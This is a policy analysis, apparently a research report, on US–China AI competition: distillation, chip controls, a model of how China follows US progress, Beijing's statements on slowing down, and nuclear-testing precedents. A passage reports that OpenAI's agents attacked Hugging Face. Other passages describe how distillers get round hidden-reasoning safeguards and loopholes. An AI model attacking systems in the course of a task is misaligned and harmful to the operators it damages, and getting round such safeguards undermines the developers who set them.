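The Federal Reserve's ratio compares whole countries, including many chips that frontier labs don't use. The ratio between leading labs is more relevant to who builds the best model. But if that ratio were about five, compute would explain nearly the whole lead, and following the West would save Chinese labs less than a month.

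The estimate depends just as much on how long a lead each doubling of compute gives. Astral Codex Ten says that a tenfold advantage in compute corresponds to one or two years, or between 3.6 and 7.2 months a doubling. At 7.2 months, 16 times the compute would give a lead of 29 months, and following would have to explain 22 of them. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, an American research group, gives an estimate closer to IFP's. He told the Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap, which the newspaper puts at three to six months, could almost double. Following probably saves China several months, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it saves three or ten.

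### Do Chinese developers simply use their chips better?

If Chinese engineers have found their own ways to get more out of each chip, the table overstates how much of China's progress came from following the West. There is some evidence that they have. Chan told Congress about DeepSeek's sparse attention, which lets a model process long texts without comparing every word with every other. Z.ai has since adopted it. Moonshot developed a different method that handles up to a million tokens with much less memory. Chinese companies also store their models' parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory and makes the models faster. Brookings notes that American companies do this too, but that efficiency is much more central to Chinese research because of the chip shortage.

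A lasting efficiency advantage of a factor of two would be worth 3.25 months at IFP's rate, or half of what IFP attributes to distillation. But it would be hard to keep. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, and OpenAI can read them. Anson Ho of Epoch sees little reason to expect labs with few chips to find better methods faster than labs with many, because finding them takes experiments, which require chips. Anthropic makes the same argument. It has an interest in doing so, but the reasoning is sound.

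Chinese efficiency research would continue during a slowdown because it does not depend on new American models. American companies could adopt the results even if their own research had slowed, so the work would speed up both countries and probably shrink the American lead less than one might expect.

### The chip shortage

China's ability to progress alone depends above all on chips. The United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, according to IFP. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories also cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as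 much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Huawei has developed its own network for this, but Epoch AI says it has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. That is still a big improvement on the connection Huawei's Ascend 910C chip used before, which was less than a tenth as fast as Nvidia's.

Chinese companies have far more compute than Chinese factories could supply because they also use American chips. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. This year Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. Smugglers have brought in other chips, and American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5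 billion. But mostly, Chinese companies rent chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model there on about 300 rented servers, and planned to fly home with it. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Enforcement can reduce China's access to chips. When Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The American rule on overseas data centres, in force since November, also affects renting.

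Export controls could be working even though China keeps producing good models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the controls affect a whole industry more than they affect any one training run. A company can put most of its chips into its next model, but then it has few left for experiments or customers. DeepSeek, for example, lacked the compute to offer V4 to large numbers of customers, according to a CFR analysis. AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

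Chip controls also limit how much Chinese companies can gain by following American ones. IFP notes that the smaller a Chinese model is relative to a large American one, the less it learns from it, and a company with few chips has to train smaller models. Qian points out that Chinese and American developers train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, so data cannot make up for the shortage of chips.

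### Can American companies stop the copying?

American companies have begun to protect their models from being copied, which could slow China even without an American slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, because a student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. They use software to spot customers who seem to be harvesting outputs, and they have moved to close a loophole, discovered in August, that exposed the hidden reasoning. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses as attempted distillation.

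Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and that they may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. Outsiders have not checked either claim, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

Chinese companies have several ways to learn from Western models. A grey market of "transfer stations" resells access to Claude through foreign servers, and some of these businesses sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved substantially when trained on the reconstructions. In coding, the most useful information is difficult to hide, because a customer who asks Claude to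 repair a program has to see which files it changed and which tests it ran. A Chinese developer can run the same tests, keep the solutions that pass and train on them.

Companies can also copy from another developer, as Moonshot has apparently begun to do with Google's and Meta's models. Safeguards therefore work better when every frontier company has them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint system against distillation, according to Fudan University, and IFP wants Congress to clarify that companies can share information about distillation without breaking antitrust law.

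Chinese models are usually three to six months behind, according to a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months because of the safeguards and the new chip rule. That would be evidence that Chinese companies depend on American resources, but it wouldn't show how much they depend on distillation in particular, because both measures took effect within a few months of each other.

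### Limiting American compute

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. In the first, American companies would have less compute or be less able to use AI for AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

Suppose the law halved American companies' compute. Their advantage would fall from 16 times to eight, or three doublings, and the lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still recovered 6.5 months, the actual lead would be 3.25 months. If it still recovered half the lead, which seems more likely because there would be less to copy, the actual lead would be nearly five months. On the more pessimistic assumption that distillation still recovered 6.5 months, American companies would have to give up three-quarters of their compute before China drew level.

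This calculation describes a single cut, after which both countries' compute grows equally fast. A fixed cap would shrink the American lead much more, because the United States would lose another 3.25 months each time Chinese compute doubled while American compute stayed the same. The lead would depend on how well export controls slowed the growth of Chinese compute, and a government that wanted a long-lasting cap would have to raise it from time to time.

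Limits on using AI for AI research are harder to measure in months of lead. IFP suggests moving compute from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to serving customers. American companies would keep their chips, so they could quickly return to full speed if China came too close.

### Releasing models later

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies delay only their public releases. If following American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and the companies wait an extra six months to release, those developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' best models might stay the same or even grow.

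The argument depends on Chinese companies learning mainly from released models. They would still hear about new methods from employees, and delaying a model's release gives thieves more time to steal it. IFP believes that well-resourced, state-backed hackers can already steal model weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it. Delaying a release without much better security could therefore give China a model that its companies would otherwise have had to imitate.

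### A simple model of following

A simple model shows how these effects combine. It is only an illustration, and its central numbers are assumptions. Let *g* be the American lead, measured in months of progress at today's pace. Each month it changes by

*a* − *r* − *k* × *g*,

where *a* is the American pace (1 today), *r* is the pace China would manage without following, and *k* is the strength of following. China's total pace is *r* + *k* × *g*, so China gains more from following when it is further behind.

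Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the lead is steady at seven months. Then *k* × 7 must equal 0.5, so *k* is about 0.071. If the United States slows to three-quarters of its present pace, the lead shrinks to about five months after a year and eventually settles at 3.5 months. China's pace falls from 1 to 0.86 after a year and gradually approaches 0.75, the American pace. All of that decline is passive slowing. In this model, China overtakes only if the American pace, *a*, stays below *r*, the pace China could manage alone.

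A full pause is therefore very different from a moderate slowdown. In a full pause (*a* = 0), the lead disappears in just under ten months, compared with seven if China did not depend on following at all.

The value of *r* is uncertain. In the table, the lead before the slowdown is fixed at seven months, and the United States then slows to *a* = 0.75.

| China's pace without following (*r*) | Lead after one year (months) | China's pace after one year | What happens eventually |
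|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 0.82 | Lead settles at 4.7 months |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.86 | Lead settles at 3.5 months |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.90 | Lead settles at 1.2 months |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.96 | China overtakes after about three years |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | China overtakes after 28 months |

The United States keeps a lead of four or five months in every row after a one-year slowdown, so the choice of row matters little. Over several years, *r* decides the outcome, but observers would learn little about it in the first year because the rows differ by less than existing estimates of the lead do.

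IFP's estimate offers some support for *r* = 0.5. If China lost every benefit of following and fell from seven to 13 months behind over one year, it would have made six months of progress in that year, which is half the normal pace. But nobody knows whether the change would take a year, and IFP's figure measures how far behind China would be, not a permanent speed. If Chinese compute kept growing as fast as American compute had before the slowdown, China would eventually stop falling further behind and *r* would rise towards 1. ChinaTalk's optimism is therefore justified for a slowdown of about a year, but much less so for one of three years, unless export controls keep China's compute growing slowly.

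Safeguards against distillation also matter in the model. If they halved *k* just as the United States slowed to 0.75, China would immediately slow to 0.75 too, and the lead would stay at seven months. Chip controls instead work mainly by lowering *r*.

The same equation can represent a release delay if Chinese developers follow the best public model instead of the best American model, which may be unreleased. Suppose American companies keep developing models at their normal pace but start releasing each one six months later. In the first six months, the American lead in public models falls from seven months to about two, while the true lead, which counts unreleased models, grows to about eight. After a year, the public lead is about four months and the true lead is nearly ten. Politicians who watched only the public rankings might abandon the policy in the first six months, when China would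 seem to be catching up.

The model leaves out many things, most importantly recursive self-improvement. It treats the American pace as something the United States can choose and China's unaided pace as fixed. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a developer with a better model will also improve it faster, and a lead of a few months could become decisive. A Chinese company that reached that point while American companies were holding back could then pass them, even if *r* had been low until then. But automated research needs a lot of compute, which favours the United States. Chinese developers also could not copy an automated researcher that American companies had never built or released.

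It is unclear how close automated research is. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests show faster progress since its Mythos models, whereas Epoch's independent index showed no acceleration up to August 2026. If research is automated within a year or two, the table would deserve little trust beyond that point.

The model also assumes that China does not respond. If Alibaba and ByteDance spent more because the lead looked within reach, *r* would rise. Theft of model weights could erase most of the lead overnight, whatever the values of *r* and *k*.

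## What have Beijing and its advisers said about slowing down?

No Chinese official seems to have either offered to slow AI development or ruled it out. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing's spokespeople attacked the idea of holding China back and said almost nothing about how fast AI should be developed. Some of the government's advisers have since said more bluntly that China should not slow down without good reason. Yet China's leaders have warned several times that people could lose control of AI.

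### Whose words carry weight?

Documents from the Communist Party and the State Council are the best guide to what the state will do, because ministries negotiate the wording and local officials have to carry them out. Leaders' speeches also matter, since officials quote them to justify their plans. But leaders adapt their words to the audience. A premier addressing foreign investors, for example, has good reason to sound responsible.

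Foreign ministry spokespeople work from prepared answers and do not make AI policy. If one of them avoids a question, the leadership may not have decided yet. The commerce ministry's threats are more credible because it administers China's export controls and takes part in trade talks with Washington.

People's Daily is the Party's official newspaper. Global Times, a tabloid it owns, is more nationalistic and often goes further than officials would. Advisers and professors speak for themselves, but most depend on the state for their posts and funding and are unlikely to contradict Xi Jinping in public. If few of them call for China to slow down, that is weak evidence of what they think in private.

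Chinese statements about AI safety are also hard to translate because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who wants AI to be "safe" may be thinking of runaway agents or of political unrest at home.

### How the ministries replied

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his first essay, a Reuters journalist asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. According to the Chinese news portal Sina, Guo said that all sides should promote open, inclusive and beneficial AI, and that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance. He did not say whether AI should develop more slowly.

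Guo's answer sounds more dismissive in some English versions than in Chinese. The state news agency Xinhua used the word "fear-mongering" in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), as if Guo thought that warnings about AI were exaggerated. Someone who read only that version could easily conclude that Beijing had dismissed the risks of AI. Global Times translated the phrase as "spreading threat narratives", which is closer to the original and fits the part of the question about China.

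Bloomberg asked Guo for a fuller answer the next day and mentioned biological weapons. He replied that the faster AI develops, the more important it becomes to calibrate regulation and strengthen safeguards against losing control of it. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before. He also said no country or company could find an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)).

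Amodei starts from much the same premise, that safeguards have to keep up with capabilities. But he wants to slow the capabilities down, whereas Guo spoke only of improving the safeguards. In the Semafor article *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) writes that Beijing dismissed the American calls. That may well be Beijing's attitude, but Guo did not go that far on either day.

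The commerce ministry probably did not reply to Amodei. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry had called his essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, but the ministry had used almost the same words several days earlier, before the essay appeared. It was then responding to a notice of 8 September in which American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

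In that earlier statement, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and said American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It also said the risks of large models were multiplying as the technology advanced, and offered constructive talks on equal terms. The statement is good evidence of how Beijing will respond to sanctions over distillation, but we can infer little from it about Beijing's views on slowing AI development.

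### Does Beijing object to slowing, or to containment?

State media objected to containment. In its editorial of 13 September, Global Times accepted that rapid progress in AI had brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, which it called a problem for all humanity. But it complained that Amodei wanted to cut off China's chips first, widen the American lead and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. It called this a "Cold War playbook", in the translation used by NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. It argued that controlling the pace would be meaningless without China, because splitting the industry would itself make a loss of control more likely.

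People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, as writing that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted in the article, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate on pacing while trying to hold it back. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, thought that companies also benefited from making frightening claims about AI, because the claims raised their valuations and made it harder for others to enter the industry.

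Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, was more generous about Amodei's motives. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), he wrote that he believed Amodei wanted to reduce the danger, and that the risks from AI agents were already becoming real in Anthropic's and OpenAI's labs. But he thought Amodei also wanted the slowdown to become a cage for Chinese AI. Schaefer of Trivium China says Beijing has much the same attitude.

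Beijing might consider a slowdown that came without chip restrictions. OhmyNews interprets the Chinese reaction similarly, as mainly an objection to an American company deciding how fast AI should develop. It also notes that Altman and Musk publicly endorsed pacing without endorsing the measures against China. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报 that China and the United States disagree about who defines the safety rules and how to balance safety with development (*中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*). He thinks some of Amodei's measures have a legitimate basis in security or intellectual property, but that they become competition policy when they are judged by whether they delay China.

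However, if Beijing did not want to slow down anyway, Amodei's demands let it refuse by objecting to containment, without having to defend a race. Some Chinese commentators would distrust American restraint even if it came without new chip controls. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told Qi that talk of slowing down was a face-saving excuse for American companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

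Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, made a related complaint in July, two months before Amodei's essay. Its commentator accused the United States of limiting the release of advanced models in the name of safety so that other countries would fall behind. He was writing about government restrictions on who could use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A delay that also applied to American customers would be harder to describe this way, but a Chinese reader who already held this view would probably still suspect a trick.

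### What the advisers said in Hong Kong

The clearest opposition to slowing down came at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He said that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on China's AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace, according to The Free Press Journal.

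Both men would accept some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted to require companies to report incidents, and compared AI to civil aviation, in which strict safety rules have not prevented innovation. But those rules can delay a new airliner for years, because it cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it.

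Gao's exception, a ban on systems that change their own goals, might cover part of what worries Amodei about recursive self-improvement. It would prohibit the most extreme form. But an AI that writes training code for its successor under human direction does not change its own goals, so the ban would probably still allow most of today's automated research.

Xue Lan, who heads an institute on AI governance at Tsinghua University and moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a regulator enforcing a rule of this kind would have to examine safe systems as well as dangerous ones before their developers went further. That would take time, so even a narrow rule might slow development somewhat, though Xue does not draw this conclusion himself. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in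 yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he says that recursive self-improvement has already begun in the industry, but he would rather continuously watch how models behave than slow their development.

Most readers learned of these remarks from summaries of a South China Morning Post article, and none of the three was announcing policy. Gao also runs a laboratory that trains large models, so limits on training could affect his own work. Still, their objections to slowing down do not depend on the export controls on chips. If the leadership hears the same objections in private, lifting those controls would make a slowdown easier to discuss but might not persuade Beijing to accept one.

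### Warnings about losing control

China's leaders warned about losing control of AI well before Amodei called for a slowdown. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. The remark is a sign that Beijing takes safety seriously, and people often quote it as one, but Ding was also arguing that a country that wants to develop AI quickly needs good safety measures.

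Premier Li Qiang was more direct at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June 2026. He said that the risks of losing control of technology were "increasingly prominent" and that failing to keep governance up to pace could have serious consequences, according to The Standard. In the same speech, he praised the speed of progress. Like Guo three months later, he wanted governance to catch up with AI but did not suggest delaying AI development until it did.

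Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay the same weekend that Amodei published his first. Rao reports that Chen listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. The Associated Press reported that he also wanted the country to move faster in building a system to prevent and manage AI risks. Chen runs an intelligence agency, and he could support strict controls on what AI tells Chinese citizens while wanting the most capable models for his own staff. His essay shows that senior officials think AI could endanger the Party, but that doesn't mean they would want less capable models.

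Xi has also raised the subject, in Shanghai in July and when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November. After the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing called for more coordination to manage safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Officials could cite any of these warnings to justify either a slowdown, by arguing that governance had fallen behind, as Li feared, or carrying on, by arguing that better safeguards were enough.

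### Chinese scientists who want limits

Some Chinese scientists have supported much firmer limits than the government has. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

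The most relevant case may be a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Yao and Xue both signed the statement. Such a rule would be closer to Amodei's speed limit than Gao's exception is, because it covers self-improvement in general. But it would still permit any amount of automated research that a person had approved.

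Other scientists ask for better engineering and supervision. He Jifeng, a computer scientist in Shanghai, wants developers to mathematically verify how a system behaves, according to Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026). Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, said that looking for flaws after a model is finished no longer works well enough, partly because some models can already carry out attacks by themselves. Experts quoted in the article want oversight to begin during research and development. China's current system, which registers models before release, does not cover that stage, so their proposal could delay some training if the government adopted it.

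Nobody knows how much influence these scientists have. The authorities have let Yao, one of the most respected computer scientists in China, sign international statements without visible punishment. This suggests that Beijing tolerates the argument, but it has not adopted it. The advisers who spoke in Hong Kong may have been closer to official thinking because they were saying what officials wanted to hear.

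### What China proposes instead

China has presented its own plans for governing AI since October 2023, when it published the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on a system's level of risk. It also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that stop other countries from developing AI. China therefore treats access to AI technology as part of good governance, whereas Amodei thinks slowing down safely requires restricting China's access.

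In a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, Li announced plans for an international AI cooperation organisation led by China. He said the world urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development with security, according to TRT Global's *Kína globális konszenzusra szólít fel az MI fejlesztésének és biztonságának egyensúlyáról*. He warned that AI would become the privilege of a few countries and companies if monopolies and blockades continued, and he called a shortage of chips and computing power an obstacle. He offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries.

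These proposals suit China's interests, because China has many allies at the United Nations, its open models are popular in poorer countries, and a rule against blockades would help it buy chips. The proposals could still be sincere. Washington has also given Beijing little reason to expect a fair hearing elsewhere, since the American plan for a pacing agreement starts with companies in democracies.

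A slowdown negotiated at the United Nations would probably come too late for anyone who shares Amodei's fear of a crisis within 6 to 12 months. Well over a hundred governments would have to agree on how to measure capability and who could inspect data centres, although only two countries have companies at or near the frontier. China could support the United Nations for years without having to limit any training runs.

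### The talks with Washington

China has also been willing to talk to the United States directly. According to the commerce ministry, Xi and Trump had agreed by 9 September that their governments should hold talks on AI.

| 2026 | Event | What it produced on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **24 September** | The commerce ministry announces the first AI talks, held under the arrangements for trade consultations | A first exchange of views |
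| **26 September** | Trump and Xi conclude their summit in Washington | A plan for a channel to report AI incidents |
| **10 November** | Bessent describes his hopes for Shenzhen | An expected exchange of methods for testing models |
| **16–17 November** | The United States tightens chip rules and China threatens countermeasures | Nothing |
| **19 November** | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | General support for human control of AI |

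The announcement of the first talks, carried by Hong Kong Commercial Daily, puts AI alongside tariffs and farm exports. This may help the talks continue, because both presidents care about trade. It also means either government could use cooperation on AI safety as a bargaining chip in a dispute over farm exports such as soybeans.

The incident channel is the most concrete result. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese platform in July instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American military operation, and a quick call from Washington could have prevented retaliation. The channel itself would not slow AI development, but over time a shared record of accidents could change how dangerous both governments believe AI to be, and therefore how willing they are to slow down.

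The US-China AI safety channel may not be working yet. The two governments announced on 26 September that they would establish it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By 19 November, The Straits Times was describing an agreement "in principle" to explore such a mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. In Hong Kong, Gong said the two sides still had to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents to report.

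The American and Chinese governments use different names for the technology. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said after the September summit that both leaders had agreed on the term. When a journalist asked about this, China's foreign ministry said that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, but it kept saying "artificial intelligence", which was a polite way of not agreeing. The difference would matter a great deal in a treaty that limited superintelligence, though it matters little for a hotline.

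### Did the presidents agree on "minimum guardrails"?

Reports from Shenzhen conflict on what Trump and Xi agreed to. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, based on a television interview Trump gave to NBC. In the interview, Trump said that he and Xi shared a strong interest in the subject and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed a definition.

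Trump's own words do not support the headline. The two leaders' view that guardrails would be good is only an opinion and sets no rule that anyone could comply with. The Straits Times' account of the Chinese statement mentions coordination and human control but no guardrails. Trump and Xi probably expressed general support for some minimum of safety without agreeing on any particular measure. Bessent described a more specific promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, but it concerns how armies use AI.

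Sources also conflict on whether the two governments held a second round of AI talks in Shenzhen. Bessent said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But according to The Free Press Journal, the South China Morning Post found that he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI there.

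Both reports can be right, because Bessent was describing a plan. The presidents talked about AI in a meeting that lasted about an hour and also covered trade, farming, Iran and oil. There is no public evidence that officials held a separate session on AI. They might have met privately, but governments usually announce such meetings when they want credit for cooperating. Until one government announces a session, it is safer to assume that only the first round of talks has taken place.

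Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either country may develop AI. The incident channel applies after something has gone wrong. An exchange of testing methods could delay a model only if a government made companies pass the tests first, and neither government has promised the other that it will. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress superintelligence. Sun told The Straits Times that the summits should be judged by whether they lead to working arrangements, but there is little evidence so far on which to judge them.

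### What would Beijing say to a real slowdown?

All the Chinese statements about slowing responded to proposals. Amodei runs a company, and his country's president opposed the idea within a day, so Guo had no American offer to accept. He would have gained nothing by promising Chinese restraint in response to an essay. Even a government willing to slow down might have answered as he did.

A rough calculation shows how little his answers should change anyone's mind. Suppose we begin by thinking there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept a fair mutual slowdown. A willing Beijing would probably still have declined to endorse an essay that demanded tighter chip controls, say with a probability of 90%. For an unwilling Beijing, the probability might be 98%. After seeing it decline, we should lower our estimate from 30% to

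0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 28%.

The inputs are guesses, but the result would be similar for any numbers under which both kinds of government would be likely to decline. The warnings about losing control are also weak evidence, because even a government that meant to race would want to appear responsible. The remarks in Hong Kong deserve somewhat more weight, because Gao and Gong chose to defend fast development when they could have complained only about export controls, as many others had.

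The statements are more useful as a guide to what Beijing would ask for. Chinese officials and scholars have repeatedly said they want equal treatment, access to technology and a say in writing the rules. If an American government proposed a slowdown while tightening chip controls, it would probably get the reaction Amodei got. If it offered some relief on chips instead, it would learn more from Beijing's answer, but it would also give up part of the advantage that makes Americans feel safe enough to slow down.

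If American companies actually slowed down, Chinese leaders would see them give up revenue, which is harder to dismiss as marketing than an essay. They would also hear from generals and executives who saw a chance to catch up. The leaders' statements so far don't show which would influence them more, and they may not have decided. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but unless Trump changes his mind about regulation, Xi won't have to respond to an American slowdown there either.

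## Has China matched other countries' restraint before?

China has matched other countries' restraint in some fields, but in the best-documented case China took almost four years to do so. It has usually reacted to American advances in AI within months. No American government has yet offered to slow AI, so the evidence on restraint has to come from other fields: nuclear tests, nuclear arsenals, anti-satellite missiles and the editing of human embryos. All of these differ from AI in important ways.

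### Nuclear testing

The United States and France both began moratoriums on nuclear tests in 1992, and Russia had already stopped testing. China "was not ready to stop" (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*) and carried out seven more tests before beginning its own moratorium on 30 July 1996. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry says only the United States signed before it.

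The Americans and Russians had less to lose than China by stopping nuclear tests. Kulacki (2025), in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Russian and 45 Chinese, and notes that designers learn less from each additional test. China's designers still needed to perfect a warhead small enough for a road-mobile missile. In 2002, Kulacki heard a Chinese weapons scientist tell colleagues that the two superpowers had wanted the test ban in order to lock in their advantage.

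The prospect of a ban also made China test faster. In 1985, the Soviet Union stopped testing and challenged the United States to agree to a treaty. *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015) describes how the physicist Deng Jiaxian, dying of cancer, called two colleagues to his hospital bed in 1986. They wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the other powers might soon need no more tests and agree to ban them, so China had to hurry. The committee approved the report and paid for the tests. China hurried again while negotiating the test ban treaty, testing six times in the 25 months to July 1996, more than twice its average rate, according to *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000). If governments announced a cap on AI training two years in advance, developers everywhere would have the same reason to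 rush.

When China stopped nuclear testing, its government said that it had established "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force" (*Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China*, 1996). This suggests that China stopped partly because it already had the weapons it needed. But Gill and Medeiros report that weapons scientists and military officials thought China was "not technically ready" and wanted more tests. The foreign ministry argued that China's reputation was at stake, and the leadership sided with the ministry.

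Other countries' restraint probably strengthened the diplomats' case. After France finished its last tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Its Central Asian neighbours protested, and Japan had frozen its grants to China in 1995. But Gill and Medeiros think the leadership may have decided in principle to sign by 1993 or earlier. In October 1993, China promised to help conclude a treaty by 1996, and it kept that promise (*China and the CTBT Negotiations*). American restraint therefore contributed to China's decision, but the process took years and other countries acted too.

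Nobody can be certain that China has kept to its moratorium. In February 2026, the United States accused it of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The international monitoring system can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (Hansler and Atwood's *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (2026)). A station in Kazakhstan recorded two much smaller events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. A Norwegian seismologist told NPR that he could neither confirm nor deny a test, and China called the accusation groundless (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)).

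The United States says China muffled its explosions by setting them off in large caverns. It has since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect such tests (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The treaty's procedures for investigating suspected tests cannot be used until it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

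### The size of the arsenal

China had about 300 warheads in 1994 (Los Angeles Times, 1994), while the United States and Russia each had many thousands. China's leaders thought that a few weapons able to survive an attack would deter one. They were not matching the superpowers' restraint, since the superpowers had shown so little. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, a dissertation written long before China's recent build-up, predicted that China would respond even to an intolerable American threat by targeting vulnerable command systems, at least at first, rather than by copying American deployments.

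The superpowers then made deep cuts. The American stockpile fell from about 23,000 warheads in 1986 to about 3,700 in 2023. China did not join them, and its conditions for talks kept changing. In the early 1980s it said it would consider negotiating once the superpowers had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" cuts, and Gill and Medeiros thought it might later add conditions about the quality of the weapons.

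China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly since about 2020. The Pentagon estimates that it has more than 600 warheads and could have over 1,000 by 2030 (National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*). Most of this growth took place while the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, still limited American and Russian deployments. Limits on American numbers evidently did not stop China from building more. But China may have been reacting to other American programmes, such as missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, which could threaten a small nuclear force. Beijing might similarly pay little attention to a Western pause in AI training if it was more worried about American cyber weapons or chip controls.

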